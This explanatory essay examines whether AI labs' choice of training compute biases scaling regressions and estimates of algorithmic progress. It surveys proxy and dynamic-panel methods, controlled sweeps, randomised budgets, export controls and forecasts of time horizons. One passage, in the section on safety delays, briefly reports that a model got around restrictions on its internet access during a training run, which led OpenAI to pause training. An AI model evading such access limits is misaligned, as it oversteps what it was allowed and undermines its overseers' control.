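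Changes in training compute that a lab planned long ago are useful for scaling regressions because the reasons for them are unrelated to the latest results. They are less useful if labs also design methods especially for their largest runs.

### A ninefold gap

One reader of an early version of Whitfill and Wu's study tested the cost-share rule on Anthropic. The reader supposed that doubling the number of researchers would raise research output 1.5-fold and doubling the number of chips would raise it 1.18-fold, which implies elasticities of about 0.58 and 0.24. Under the rule, Anthropic should then spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. The reader thought the actual ratio was about 0.28, roughly a ninth of that, and concluded that one of the rule's assumptions was probably wrong.

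Whitfill replied that the best available figures were for OpenAI, which had reportedly spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. The ratio of salaries to research compute was therefore 0.7, which reduces the gap to 3.6-fold. Epoch AI's later figures for Anthropic imply a similar ratio, at most 0.7 in 2025.

But Whitfill agreed that the model of a cost-minimising lab might be wrong. Fast hiring may make each new employee more expensive, bulk discounts may make each additional chip cheaper, and both effects may have changed over the years.

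Hiring costs could explain the remaining gap only if another researcher cost Anthropic about 3.6 times the wage, or even more if chips are also worth more than their price. Bulk discounts could explain some of the gap, but they would have to be very large to explain most of it. A simpler possibility is that the reader underestimated the value of extra chips or overestimated that of extra researchers, since neither figure comes from a measurement.

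### Investors and races

Cunningham and colleagues note that labs fund most of their spending with outside investment, which depends on what investors expect rather than on current revenue. According to Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's total expenses were about twice its revenue in 2025, MiniMax's were six times and Z.ai's nearly twelve times.

The cost-share rule can still hold when a lab spends investors' money, because the lab can still look for the cheapest way to do a given amount of research. But the revenue shares that Douglas and Verstyuk used are invalid, at least for loss-making labs. Z.ai spent 2.7 times its revenue on staff, so the same method would give compute a negative elasticity. The cost-share rule fails if a lab buys chips to impress investors, because the lab then buys more than its research requires and compute's share of costs overstates its elasticity.

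For scaling regressions, the main question is which labs get the money. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $47 billion and that OpenAI's shares were reportedly less in demand than before. If investors give more money to labs with good models, and those labs spend it on larger training runs, labs with better methods will have more compute. A regression would then overstate the effect of compute and, by Whitfill's formula, understate algorithmic progress.

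But commercial success also depends on things other than training methods. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. To the extent that investors reward good sales staff or a good choice of market, compute can vary between labs for reasons unrelated to how well they train models.

Competition for the lead could produce the opposite bias. If labs with weaker methods spend more on compute to catch up, regressions understate the effect of compute. In June 2026, Axios put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX but warned that the lead might not last, partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI infrastructure. Google's plan is evidence that a rival was willing to spend heavily, but not that its methods were worse.

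Competition also affects how long labs train their models. Epoch AI estimates that training times for leading language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, contributing about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. It expects runs longer than about nine months to be uneconomic. Chips and methods improve during such a long run, so a lab that starts later may get a better model.

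The best length for a training run therefore depends on how fast a lab expects its methods to improve. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that runs could last more than a year if developers expected slower progress in algorithms and hardware. Conversely, a lab has a reason to stop early if it expects a better method soon. With the same chips, training for six months instead of nine cuts training compute by a third. If labs that expect rapid improvement also have better methods already, their shorter runs lower the estimated effect of compute.

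### Delays on safety grounds

In autumn 2026, two leading labs paused or delayed training for reasons largely unrelated to chips or money. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September after a security incident during a training run, as IANS reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (making AI systems follow human values and intentions).

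A decision made for safety reasons is exogenous only if it is unrelated to how good the lab's models and methods are. OpenAI's pause is probably not exogenous, because it followed an incident in which a model got around the restrictions on its internet access, and a more capable model is more likely to find a way to do that. OpenAI also said it would not resume that model's run, so the model will be missing from any later table of released models for a reason related to its abilities.

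Anthropic's delay is a better candidate. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said no specific incident had prompted it. But his wider argument is that AI is advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. A few weeks earlier, the research organisation METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, at least on well-specified tasks. If rapid progress makes a lab more cautious, the delay depends on the quality of its methods. A lab with a lead can also wait more easily than one that is behind.

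Even an exogenous delay would provide little evidence about the effect of compute, because it also changes other things. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic used the extra weeks to move technical staff to safety and security projects. This reassignment may slow the development of better methods, while the later start gives researchers more time to find them. The delay may not even reduce training compute. Anthropic still has to pay for most of its chips, which it can use for experiments or customers in the meantime, and a run that starts in January could use capacity that was not available in November.

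If the run keeps its planned size, the delay changes the model's date but not its compute. That could help to measure how fast methods improve, but six weeks is very short. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, it rises by about 14 per cent in six weeks, far less than the 41-fold spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found within developers.

Outsiders also cannot check what would have happened without the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the actual one. It accepts that there probably was a delay, because Anthropic's October prospectus had already disclosed one of more than a month and false statements there carry legal risk. Analysts would still have to rely on Anthropic for the length of the delay, as they would not for an export control with a published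 date.

### Do long contracts make compute exogenous?

A lab's compute is more plausibly exogenous when the lab ordered it long before training. Anthropic's prospectus says that its supply of compute "did not fluctuate with in-period demand". Most of its large contracts are hard to change. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported in September 2026 that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's commitments at the time either could not be cancelled or required payment regardless of use. By October, the deals in its prospectus came to roughly $800 billion.

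A lab's competitive position can change much faster than such contracts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic's revenue grew by only 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, after more than doubling in the second. He attributes this partly to Anthropic's models having weakened relative to rivals' models, and thinks that a model released in September put Anthropic back in front. No lab could have ordered chips in 2025 in response to either change.

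Contracts do less to prevent bias from lasting productivity differences between labs. If an AI lab's productivity persists as much as a typical firm's, the correlation between its productivity now and 12 to 18 months later would be about 0.6 to 0.8.

A lab's success also affects its next contracts. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding leases, rose from about $55 billion to $266 billion in the first half of 2026, while its revenue was 14 times that of a year earlier. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power and compete with it (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*). They may supply more chips to a lab they consider promising, or fewer to one that threatens their own models.

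By mid-2026, money probably no longer limited Anthropic's compute. It had raised $141.1 billion and still held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. The supply of chips mattered more in the short run, and investors could not increase it immediately. This makes Anthropic's total compute in 2026 closer to exogenous than that of a lab whose next order depends on its next funding round.

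But scaling regressions use the compute of individual models, and final training runs take only a small part of a lab's total compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which 9.6 per cent went to final training runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Over the 12-month periods studied, final training runs took 22.6 per cent of the $141 million MiniMax spent and 12.3 per cent of the $216 million Z.ai spent.

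Denain and Wu took the Chinese companies' total spending from their listing documents. They estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of operations, the speed of the chips, how fully the companies used them and the rental price. The results are uncertain. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 per cent of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and without MiniMax's video models the final runs' share of spending falls to about 12 per cent. The figures also measure spending rather than operations. Chips tend to stand idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

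Even with a fixed total, a lab has plenty of freedom to choose the size of each model after testing its methods. If final runs take 10 per cent of R&D compute, OpenAI could double their compute by cutting everything else by about 11 per cent. Anthropic likewise manages its compute as one pool shared between training, research and customers, and does not disclose the split.

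## What could separate the effect of compute from the choice of compute?

Controlled experiments can measure the effect of compute without bias from labs' choices, but outsiders can run them only on published methods and usually at small scale. Economists have statistical corrections for data on firms that choose their own inputs, but these need far more firms than the AI industry has. Natural experiments such as export controls are hard to interpret because a shortage large enough to noticeably reduce a lab's training compute is also likely to change its methods.

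### Inferring productivity from another decision

Suppose that a firm produces output from labour and capital. In logarithms,

y = β_l l + β_k k + ω + ε

where ω is productivity that the firm knows about and ε is luck or measurement error. A firm with a high ω hires more people, so a simple regression overstates the effect of labour. Eberhardt and Helmers (2019), in *Untested Assumptions and Data Slicing*, review the main remedies.

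In 1996, Olley and Pakes proposed using a firm's investment to reveal its productivity. In their model, a firm looks at its capital and its productivity and then decides how much to invest. Between two firms with the same capital, the more productive one always invests more. An analyst who sees capital k and investment i can therefore work backwards to productivity:

ω = f(i, k)

The method has two steps:

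1. The analyst regresses output on labour and a flexible function of investment and capital. The function absorbs productivity, so the coefficient on labour is no longer biased. This step cannot give the effect of capital, because capital is also part of the function.
2. The analyst predicts each firm's productivity from its productivity the year before. The prediction error, ξ, is the part that the firm did not expect. This year's capital depends on last year's investment, so it cannot have responded to ξ. The analyst looks for the value of β_k at which capital and ξ are uncorrelated.

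Many firms report no investment in some years, and the method has to drop those observations. In 2003, Levinsohn and Petrin suggested using materials or electricity instead, since every operating firm needs some.

Ackerberg, Caves and Frazer later found a flaw in the first step of both methods. If a firm chooses how much labour to use after seeing its capital and productivity, then labour depends on the same two things as investment. Firms with the same capital and investment then use the same amount of labour, so the analyst cannot estimate its effect, however large the sample. Their solution is to assume that firms choose labour before materials, when they know only part of that year's productivity. The first step then removes only ε. The second step estimates the effects of capital and labour, using this year's capital and last year's labour, neither of which can have responded to ξ.

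For an AI lab, output would be a model's performance and capital would be the lab's stock of chips. The model's training compute would take the place of labour, because the lab can adjust it at short notice. The flaw applies here too. If labs set training compute purely on the basis of their chips and the quality of their methods, any two labs that match on chips and on the proxy also have the same training compute, which leaves no difference in compute whose effect could be measured. The analyst needs differences in training compute that have some other cause, such as a customer contract that ties up chips for a month.

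### What would reveal the quality of a lab's methods?

Chip orders are the closest equivalent of investment in Olley and Pakes's method, which requires productivity to be the only unobserved influence on investment. But a lab's orders also depend on the funding investors offer, the number of chips suppliers will sell it and the demand it expects from customers. An analyst who ignored these influences would mistake an increase in orders caused by more funding for evidence of a better training method.

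The method also assumes that better labs order more chips. Josephson quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that companies usually respond to efficiency gains by spending more on training. But OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 after finding better methods. The calculation would still work if better labs always ordered fewer chips, but not if some ordered more and others fewer. The proxy method therefore relies on an assumption about how labs adjust their compute when their methods improve, which is one of the questions it should help to settle.

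Experimental compute could serve as a proxy, as materials do for firms, but labs rarely disclose it. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that it was a third of training compute at every lab, and an estimate made that way can't serve as a proxy because it adds no information to training compute. A lab with better methods might also need fewer experiments. Eberhardt and Helmers raise the same concern about materials, since a more productive firm may waste less.

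The results of a lab's small experiments would make a better proxy. Whitfill suspects that labs choose their compute after seeing such results. If every lab published the loss that its latest recipe achieved with a fixed, small amount of compute, an analyst could compare models whose methods had looked equally good when the labs decided how large to make them. Small runs would miss some of a method's advantages, but these would cause no selection bias if the lab could not foresee them either. Labs have little reason to publish such results, because rivals could use them to judge how good the labs' methods are.

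### Using a lab's past decisions

Dynamic-panel methods do not need a proxy. They assume that productivity carries over from one period to the next at a steady rate:

ω_t = ρω_(t−1) + ξ_t

Let P be a model's performance, x the logarithm of its training compute and k the effect of compute. Subtracting ρ times the previous period's equation removes the part of productivity that carried over. Leaving aside luck and constants, the result is

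P_t − ρP_(t−1) = k(x_t − ρx_(t−1)) + ξ_t

The lab may still choose its current compute in response to ξ_t, the new part of productivity. But it chose its past compute before ξ_t occurred, so past compute can serve as an instrument for current compute.

Arellano and Bond's version uses past levels of an input to predict its later changes. This removes permanent differences between firms, but it requires at least four periods of data and works poorly for inputs that change slowly. If an input keeps 95 per cent of its value from one year to the next, its level two years ago predicts this year's change with a coefficient of only about −0.05, and random shocks account for most of the change. Blundell and Bond addressed this by also using past changes to predict current levels.

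These methods make no assumption about how firms choose their inputs, so according to Jaumandreu they work even when firms have market power, unlike the usual proxy methods. But in practice they often give less plausible results. Jaumandreu shows that the two approaches should agree, apart from sampling error, if the assumptions behind both are right. In a sample of more than 5,000 US firms, they disagreed under a Cobb-Douglas production function but agreed under a more flexible one.

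That sample had 60,000 observations, while Whitfill and Wu's data on AI labs have 27, from four companies. Mertens and colleagues have 122 models from major developers, but from only ten companies. Proxy and dynamic-panel methods rely on having many firms, so that any one firm's unusual circumstances average out. With four or ten companies, a single decision by OpenAI could change the result.

Irregular gaps between releases are another problem. De Loecker and Syverson describe firms whose productivity has a correlation of about 0.75 from one year to the next. If productivity at AI labs is equally persistent, about 93 per cent of an advantage survives a three-month gap between models, but only 65 per cent survives an 18-month gap. An analyst who used the same ρ for both gaps would subtract the wrong amount. The analyst could let ρ depend on the gap, but would still lack data on models that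 a lab trained and never released.

Past compute is a valid instrument only if it is unrelated to this year's improvement in methods. This assumption about timing is also doubtful, because it fails if a lab ordered chips last year after an early experiment looked promising.

Similar results from several of these methods would not be very reassuring. Eberhardt and Helmers estimated the productivity of British high-technology firms in several ways. The estimates were highly correlated, but the results differed substantially when they related each set of estimates to the firms' patents.

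### Training one method at several scales

These corrections are unnecessary if an experimenter sets the size of every training run. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of fixed sizes on different amounts of text, trained models of different sizes with fixed compute budgets, and fitted their formula to the results.

The first two approaches both implied that parameters and training tokens should increase in equal proportion. The third implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's scale, although DeepMind trained Chinchilla on only 20 per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the disagreement to the fitting procedure. Their refitted formula also implied about 20 tokens per parameter. Confidence intervals as narrow as the original ones would have required about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500.

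The experimental control had removed the selection bias but not this error. The correction raised the data exponent by about four times its standard error. A later re-analysis, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), confirmed the advice to scale parameters and tokens together.

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula is less reliable for predicting the loss of models much larger than those in the experiment. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a new formula. In one test far outside the range of the fitted data, the older formula's error was about six times as large as the new one's, but in another the two errors were nearly equal. An experiment identifies the effect of scale over the range it covers, and estimates outside that range depend on the formula.

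A slope from an experiment can also correct estimates from released models. If k is already known, an analyst can subtract the contribution of compute from each model's performance and relate only the remainder to the release date:

P − k log₁₀ C = a + bt + ε

If better labs tend to train larger or smaller models, this no longer biases b, because the analyst doesn't estimate k from differences between labs. In the earlier example of two labs, every score rose by 15 points in a year while compute grew tenfold, and the regression attributed the whole rise to compute. With k fixed at its true value of 10, the regression correctly attributes 10 points to compute and 5 to better methods.

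This requires a slope that applies to every lab's methods and uses the same measure of performance as the study of progress. Most controlled sweeps measure loss, while many studies of progress use benchmarks. The estimates that take their slope from Llama or Qwen models use the same approach, but they rely on a few models that a company chose to release.

### Retraining old methods

An experimenter can measure progress itself by training an old method and a new one at several scales, then working out how much compute the old method would need to match each loss the new one reaches. The ratio between the two amounts of compute is the saving, and labs' past decisions about model size do not affect it.

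Gundlach and colleagues did this for the transformer and the LSTM and found that the saving grew with scale, so a single number cannot describe it. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This is close to Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate of 2.7-fold a year. But GPT-2 is very weak by current standards, and the saving could be quite different for a frontier model.

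The result also depends on how well the experimenter tunes each method. If the experimenter tunes an abandoned design such as the LSTM poorly, measured progress is too high.

Neither kind of experiment can test methods that labs keep secret. If frontier labs' methods are always twice as efficient as public ones, experiments on public methods give the right rate of progress but the wrong level of efficiency. These experiments understate progress at the frontier if the gap is widening and overstate it if the gap is narrowing. Outsiders also cannot reproduce private training data or most post-training.

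The labs could fill this gap, because a lab that trains a recipe at several small sizes before a major run is already doing a controlled sweep of a frontier method. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to share measurements of algorithmic efficiency at several scales. Comparing even one old and one new recipe from the same lab, trained at the same few sizes, would show how fast that lab's methods had improved, without the lab having to disclose how they work.

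### Giving researchers random budgets

A sweep shows what more compute does for a given method, but not whether researchers with more compute would find better methods. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve their algorithms. Because the budgets are random, the researchers with more compute would not be better on average to begin with.

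Such an experiment would replace a guess in Ho and Whitfill's calculations. They put the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute at about 0.67, based on compute's share of research spending. That estimate is correct only if labs buy compute and hire staff the way firms do in textbook economic models.

An experiment of this kind would have to be large. Suppose that ten times the compute makes a team's methods twice as efficient, and that teams with equal budgets typically differ from the average by a factor of 2.7. The experiment would then need about 33 teams at each budget to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. The teams would also have to keep their discoveries secret until the end. Otherwise, those with small budgets could copy the others, and extra compute would seem less useful than it is.

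Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that testing whether innovations work at frontier scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run, and that few organisations have that much. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that the proposal was feasible and thought existing machine-learning research probably covered most of what it could show.

Cunningham and colleagues propose randomly varying staff as well as experimental compute. This would show how easily staff and compute can replace each other, which Whitfill and Wu tried to infer from prices. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the experiment would be expensive and suggest two cheaper versions, one of which uses AI systems in place of human researchers. This would make it easier to repeat the experiment many times, but AI systems may need more or fewer experiments than people with good judgement do.

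The cheapest version is a survey asking managers how many times as much progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. Suppose they answer 1.2, 1.3 and 2. If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute were 1, the first two answers would multiply to give the third. Their product is only 1.56, which implies an elasticity below 1, so the two inputs are complements. A product above 2 would have implied that they are substitutes. This assumes the same type of production function as Whitfill and Wu used. But managers may not know the answers, especially if their lab has never doubled one input without the other.

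### Randomising people instead of compute

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks such as revising a report or analysing test results. Each participant got one of 13 language models or, in the control group, no AI. Merali concluded that each year of progress in models reduced the time per task by about 8 per cent, and that compute accounted for 56 per cent of this gain and algorithms for 44 per cent.

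Merali assigned people to models at random, so the people who used one model were not systematically faster to begin with than those who used another. The experiment can therefore measure the effect of using one model instead of another. But developers had already chosen how much compute to train each model with. If developers with better methods used more compute, randomly assigning users does not separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods.

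The split comes from two separate regressions. One relates the logarithm of task time to the model's release date and finds a reduction of 0.083 a year. The other relates it to training compute alone and finds a reduction of 0.061 for every tenfold increase. Compute grew about sixfold a year, so Merali attributes 0.048 of the yearly reduction to compute and the remaining 0.035 to algorithms. (These figures give a split of 58 to 42, which also appears in the paper.)

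Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the compute regression also picks up some of the effect of better algorithms. If the release date accounts for a share s of the variation in log compute, the regression attributes the same share of the yearly gain from algorithms to compute. The estimated contribution of algorithms is then only 1 − s times the true one. If s were 0.5, the true contribution would be 0.070 instead of 0.035, and algorithms would account for 84 per cent of the gain instead of 42. Merali describes a regression that includes both date and compute, but reports results only for separate regressions on each.

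Merali may also overestimate the contribution of algorithms. Merali gave the control group a release date of zero months, and the date regression has 470 observations, while the compute regression, which covers only AI users, has 316. The date regression therefore seems to include the benefit of having any AI at all. If so, the estimated total yearly gain is probably too high, and so is the part left over for algorithms.

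The estimates are also too imprecise to show how much of the yearly gain comes from compute. The 95 per cent interval for the effect of a tenfold increase in compute runs from a reduction of 0.18 to an increase of 0.06. Compute could therefore account for more than the whole yearly gain or for none of it. Even this interval may be too narrow, because it treats each participant's result as separate evidence about compute, although compute varies only between 13 models.

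The result also depends on what the experiment measures. When the models did the analytical tasks alone, ten times the compute raised their average grade by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale. When people did the same tasks with the models' help, the grade did not rise with compute. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), which reports an earlier experiment by Merali with 300 translators, found that ten times the compute increased speed by 12.3 per cent, about twice the figure from the later experiment.

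A better test of compute would randomly assign people to models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same recipe. An even better one would use models trained for the experiment, with their sizes and recipes fixed in advance.

### Shocks to the supply of compute

Whitfill names an instrument as the alternative to random assignment. It would have to change how much compute labs use without changing the quality of their algorithms. The estimated effect of compute would then be

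k̂ = (change in performance due to the shock)/(change in log compute due to the shock)

Economists who study ordinary firms have looked for such instruments for decades, and Eberhardt and Helmers conclude that no clear candidates have emerged. AI has a few possible instruments.

Export controls are the most obvious candidate. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it did not choose the affected companies based on the quality of their training methods. The restrictions can also make a large difference to compute. According to Josephson, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, while Meta used 30.8 million for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta's chips were also more powerful.

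But DeepSeek differed in its methods as well as its chip supply. It used a mixture-of-experts architecture, a form of attention that needs less memory, and lower-precision arithmetic for some calculations. Josephson credits such methods with DeepSeek's strong performance despite its limited hardware. A lab short of chips has more reason to look for these savings. DeepSeek might have found the same methods without export controls, and one successful company is weak evidence about other Chinese labs. Still, the case makes it hard to believe that a severe shortage leaves methods unchanged.

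Suppose a tenfold increase in compute truly adds 10 points to a model's score, and export controls cut a lab's compute to a tenth. With unchanged methods, its next model would score 10 points lower. If the shortage leads the lab to find methods worth 5 points, the score falls by only 5, and an analyst who attributes the whole drop to compute concludes that a tenfold increase is worth 5 points. If compute grew fourfold a year and true algorithmic progress were threefold a year, an analyst using this estimate would report 36-fold annual algorithmic progress.

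The bias could also go the other way. Export controls reduce compute for experiments as well as for training, so a lab may find fewer improvements to its methods. If its methods ended up 2 points worse, its score would fall by 12 points and compute would look more valuable than it is. The comparison does not show the effect of compute with methods held constant, but it still shows how a shortage affects performance once labs have adapted, which a government may want to know.

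Late chip deliveries are a less drastic shock. A factory problem that delays a shipment has nothing to do with the customer's algorithms. But suppliers decide which customers wait, and they may favour the most promising labs. As with a delay on safety grounds, the lab may also postpone its training run without making it smaller, and use the extra time to improve the recipe.

Power cuts and hardware failures are closer to random, and a short interruption is unlikely to change a lab's research, but they change compute too little to be useful. Losing a week of a 90-day run reduces training compute by about 8 per cent, and the lab can run for another week to make up for it. Even if it didn't, differences in efficiency between models from the same developer would hide the effect if they were as large as those Mertens and colleagues found. An analyst would need about 5,000 models, half of them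 interrupted, for the estimated effect of compute to be twice its standard error. If the shock cut compute tenfold, fewer than ten models would be enough.

Researchers can learn almost nothing from compute shocks that are too small to change labs' methods. Large shocks are informative, but they give labs a strong reason to change their methods. Fixing the method before the shock occurs avoids this problem.

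Awarding compute grants by lottery could separate the effect of compute from researchers' choice of how much to use. A public body that gives researchers access to a supercomputer normally picks the best proposals, so the winners would probably have done better even without the grant. If it drew lots among the good proposals instead, chance would decide who got the compute. Winners might still use it for experiments that improve their methods. To prevent this, the public body could require applicants to register a complete training recipe before the draw and use the grant only to run it at a larger scale. The difference in results between winners and losers would then measure the effect of compute alone, though only for the methods and scales that grant recipients use.

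| Design | What it can identify | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy for productivity | Effect of compute across labs | The proxy depends on nothing unobserved except the quality of methods, and responds in the same direction at every lab |
| Dynamic panel | Effect of compute across labs | Labs did not foresee improvements in their methods when they chose their earlier compute |
| Sweep of one method | Effect of scale for that method | The result also holds for other methods and larger models |
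| Old and new methods retrained | Progress in published methods at the scales tested | Experimenters tuned both equally well, and secret methods improve at the same rate |
| Random research budgets | Effect of experimental compute on the discovery of methods | Teams do not copy one another, and results carry over to frontier labs |
| Survey of managers | How managers think progress depends on staff and compute | Managers know what would happen if their budgets changed |
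| People randomly assigned to existing models | Effect of using one model instead of another | To credit compute: models with more compute do not also have better methods |
| Export controls | Effect of a shortage after labs have adapted | To isolate compute: scarcity does not change methods |
| Late chip deliveries | Effect of compute at the delayed labs | Suppliers do not favour better labs, and labs do not use the wait to improve their methods |
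| Outages | Effect of a small loss of compute | Labs do not make up the lost time, and there are enough models to detect the effect |
| Compute grants by lottery | Effect of compute for grant recipients | Winners use the grant for larger training runs and keep their recipe unchanged |

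## Which forecasts depend on the answer?

A forecast that continues past trends can be right even if training compute is endogenous, because those trends already reflect how labs choose their compute. But forecasting what would happen if compute growth slowed, governments capped it or AI systems took over research requires an estimate of the effect of compute itself, and errors in that estimate can change the forecast a great deal.

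### Continuing a trend or changing it

In the earlier example of two labs, ten times the compute adds 10 points to a model's score, but the best-fitting line through the released models rises by 15. An investor guessing a new model's score from its compute should use 15, because a larger model probably comes from the better lab. A government that wants to know how much a tenfold cut in compute would lower a model's score should use 10.

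The same difference applies to trends over time. The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 in March 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March 2026. Suppose that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and that each unit of log compute (a 2.7-fold increase) adds 6.5 points. Compute then accounts for 6.5 × ln 4.5 = 9.8 of the 14 points, and better methods account for 4.2. If each unit adds only 5 points, compute accounts for 7.5 points and better methods for 6.5.

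Both versions predict another 14 points next year if current trends continue. If compute stopped growing while methods kept improving at the same rate, the first would predict 4.2 points and the second 6.5.

Simple extrapolation can still fail if the trend changes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. Extending the older, slower trend would have underestimated progress, even with a perfect estimate of what compute contributes.

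### A slowdown in compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, the 2025 study by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, asks what would happen to METR's time horizon if compute grew more slowly. Their model has two parts. The time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C times algorithmic quality A. Algorithmic quality improves according to the formula that Erdil and colleagues used for research effort, but with experimental compute E as the only input. The first part gives

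growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1 per cent. In the second part, when experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the growth of A settles at λ/β times that rate. If training and experimental compute grow equally fast, then

growth of Y = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and compute also grew at a steady rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker conclude that γ(1 + λ/β) is constant, so halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of the time horizon.

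The forecast is future compute growth multiplied by the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth. This doesn't require separate estimates of γ or λ/β, so the forecast doesn't rely on a regression that assumes compute is exogenous. But any two quantities that grow steadily have a constant ratio of growth rates, whether or not one causes the other. The claim that compute growth causes horizon growth comes from the model's assumption that methods improve only because labs have more compute for experiments.

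They did test one part of the model. If γ is constant, the log of the time horizon should rise linearly with log compute within a family of models. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, a single slope of 0.454 explains 95 per cent of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, after a correction for the balance between data and parameters. At that slope, ten times the compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. This supports the link from compute to time horizon, but it does not test whether experimental compute drives the improvement in methods.

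That assumption matters a lot for the forecast. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate that methods improved 3.5-fold a year. If compute grew fourfold a year, it contributed about 52 per cent of the growth in effective compute. Suppose that compute growth halves when a milestone is still three doublings of the time horizon away:

| What drives better methods | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|
| Compute growth does not slow | 21 months |
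| It slows, and methods depend only on experimental compute | 42 months |
| It slows, but methods keep improving at the old rate | 28 months |

If compute stopped growing, their model implies that growth in the time horizon would slow towards zero. If methods kept improving at the old rate anyway, the time horizon would double about every 15 months.

An appendix adds research staff to the model. If staff keep growing 1.6-fold a year, as at OpenAI, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The calculation uses a weight of 0.67 for labour, although Ho and Whitfill had estimated that figure for compute. If the weights are swapped, the result is even closer to 50 per cent.

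For their main forecast, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information. They assumed the growth rate then stays at its 2029–2030 level and computing per dollar keeps improving as it did from 2018 to 2025. On this path, compute growth slows from about 2028, and models reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If the required success rate is 80 per cent instead of 50, the milestone comes seven years later than the simple trend implies.

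Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after compute growth has slowed. The delays also grow if each increase in compute adds less than the one before. The largest models in the two families show some sign of this, and a curve that allows for it fits slightly better. With that curve, the delay to a one-week time horizon rises from two years to seven.

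These forecasts cover benchmark performance, which may not carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that extrapolations of METR's measure greatly overestimate the length of tasks AI can complete in real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates that its coding agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. A slowdown in compute could affect success at such tasks more or less than it affects benchmark scores.

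### AI systems as researchers

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model rules out the possibility that AI researchers could keep progress going without more compute. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this could happen. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which better AI speeds up AI progress enough to keep it accelerating, with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute. The condition is

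(λ/β) × u × k > 1

Here λ/β is the returns to research effort, or how much algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent. The term u is the gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and k is the number of points that one unit of log compute adds. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms add points at the same rate as more compute. They note that this would be wrong if algorithms help more in large training runs than in small ones.

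They estimate λ/β by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. They put both growth rates at threefold a year, so the ratio is 1. With k at 6.5, u must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

For the acceleration to continue, a model that scores one point higher must raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. A 15 per cent gain eventually makes algorithmic efficiency about 15 per cent higher too, which adds 6.5 × 0.15 ≈ 1 point to the score. That point raises research productivity again. If the gain per point is smaller, each round adds less than the one before and the acceleration fades.

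For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain in a survey about Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold.

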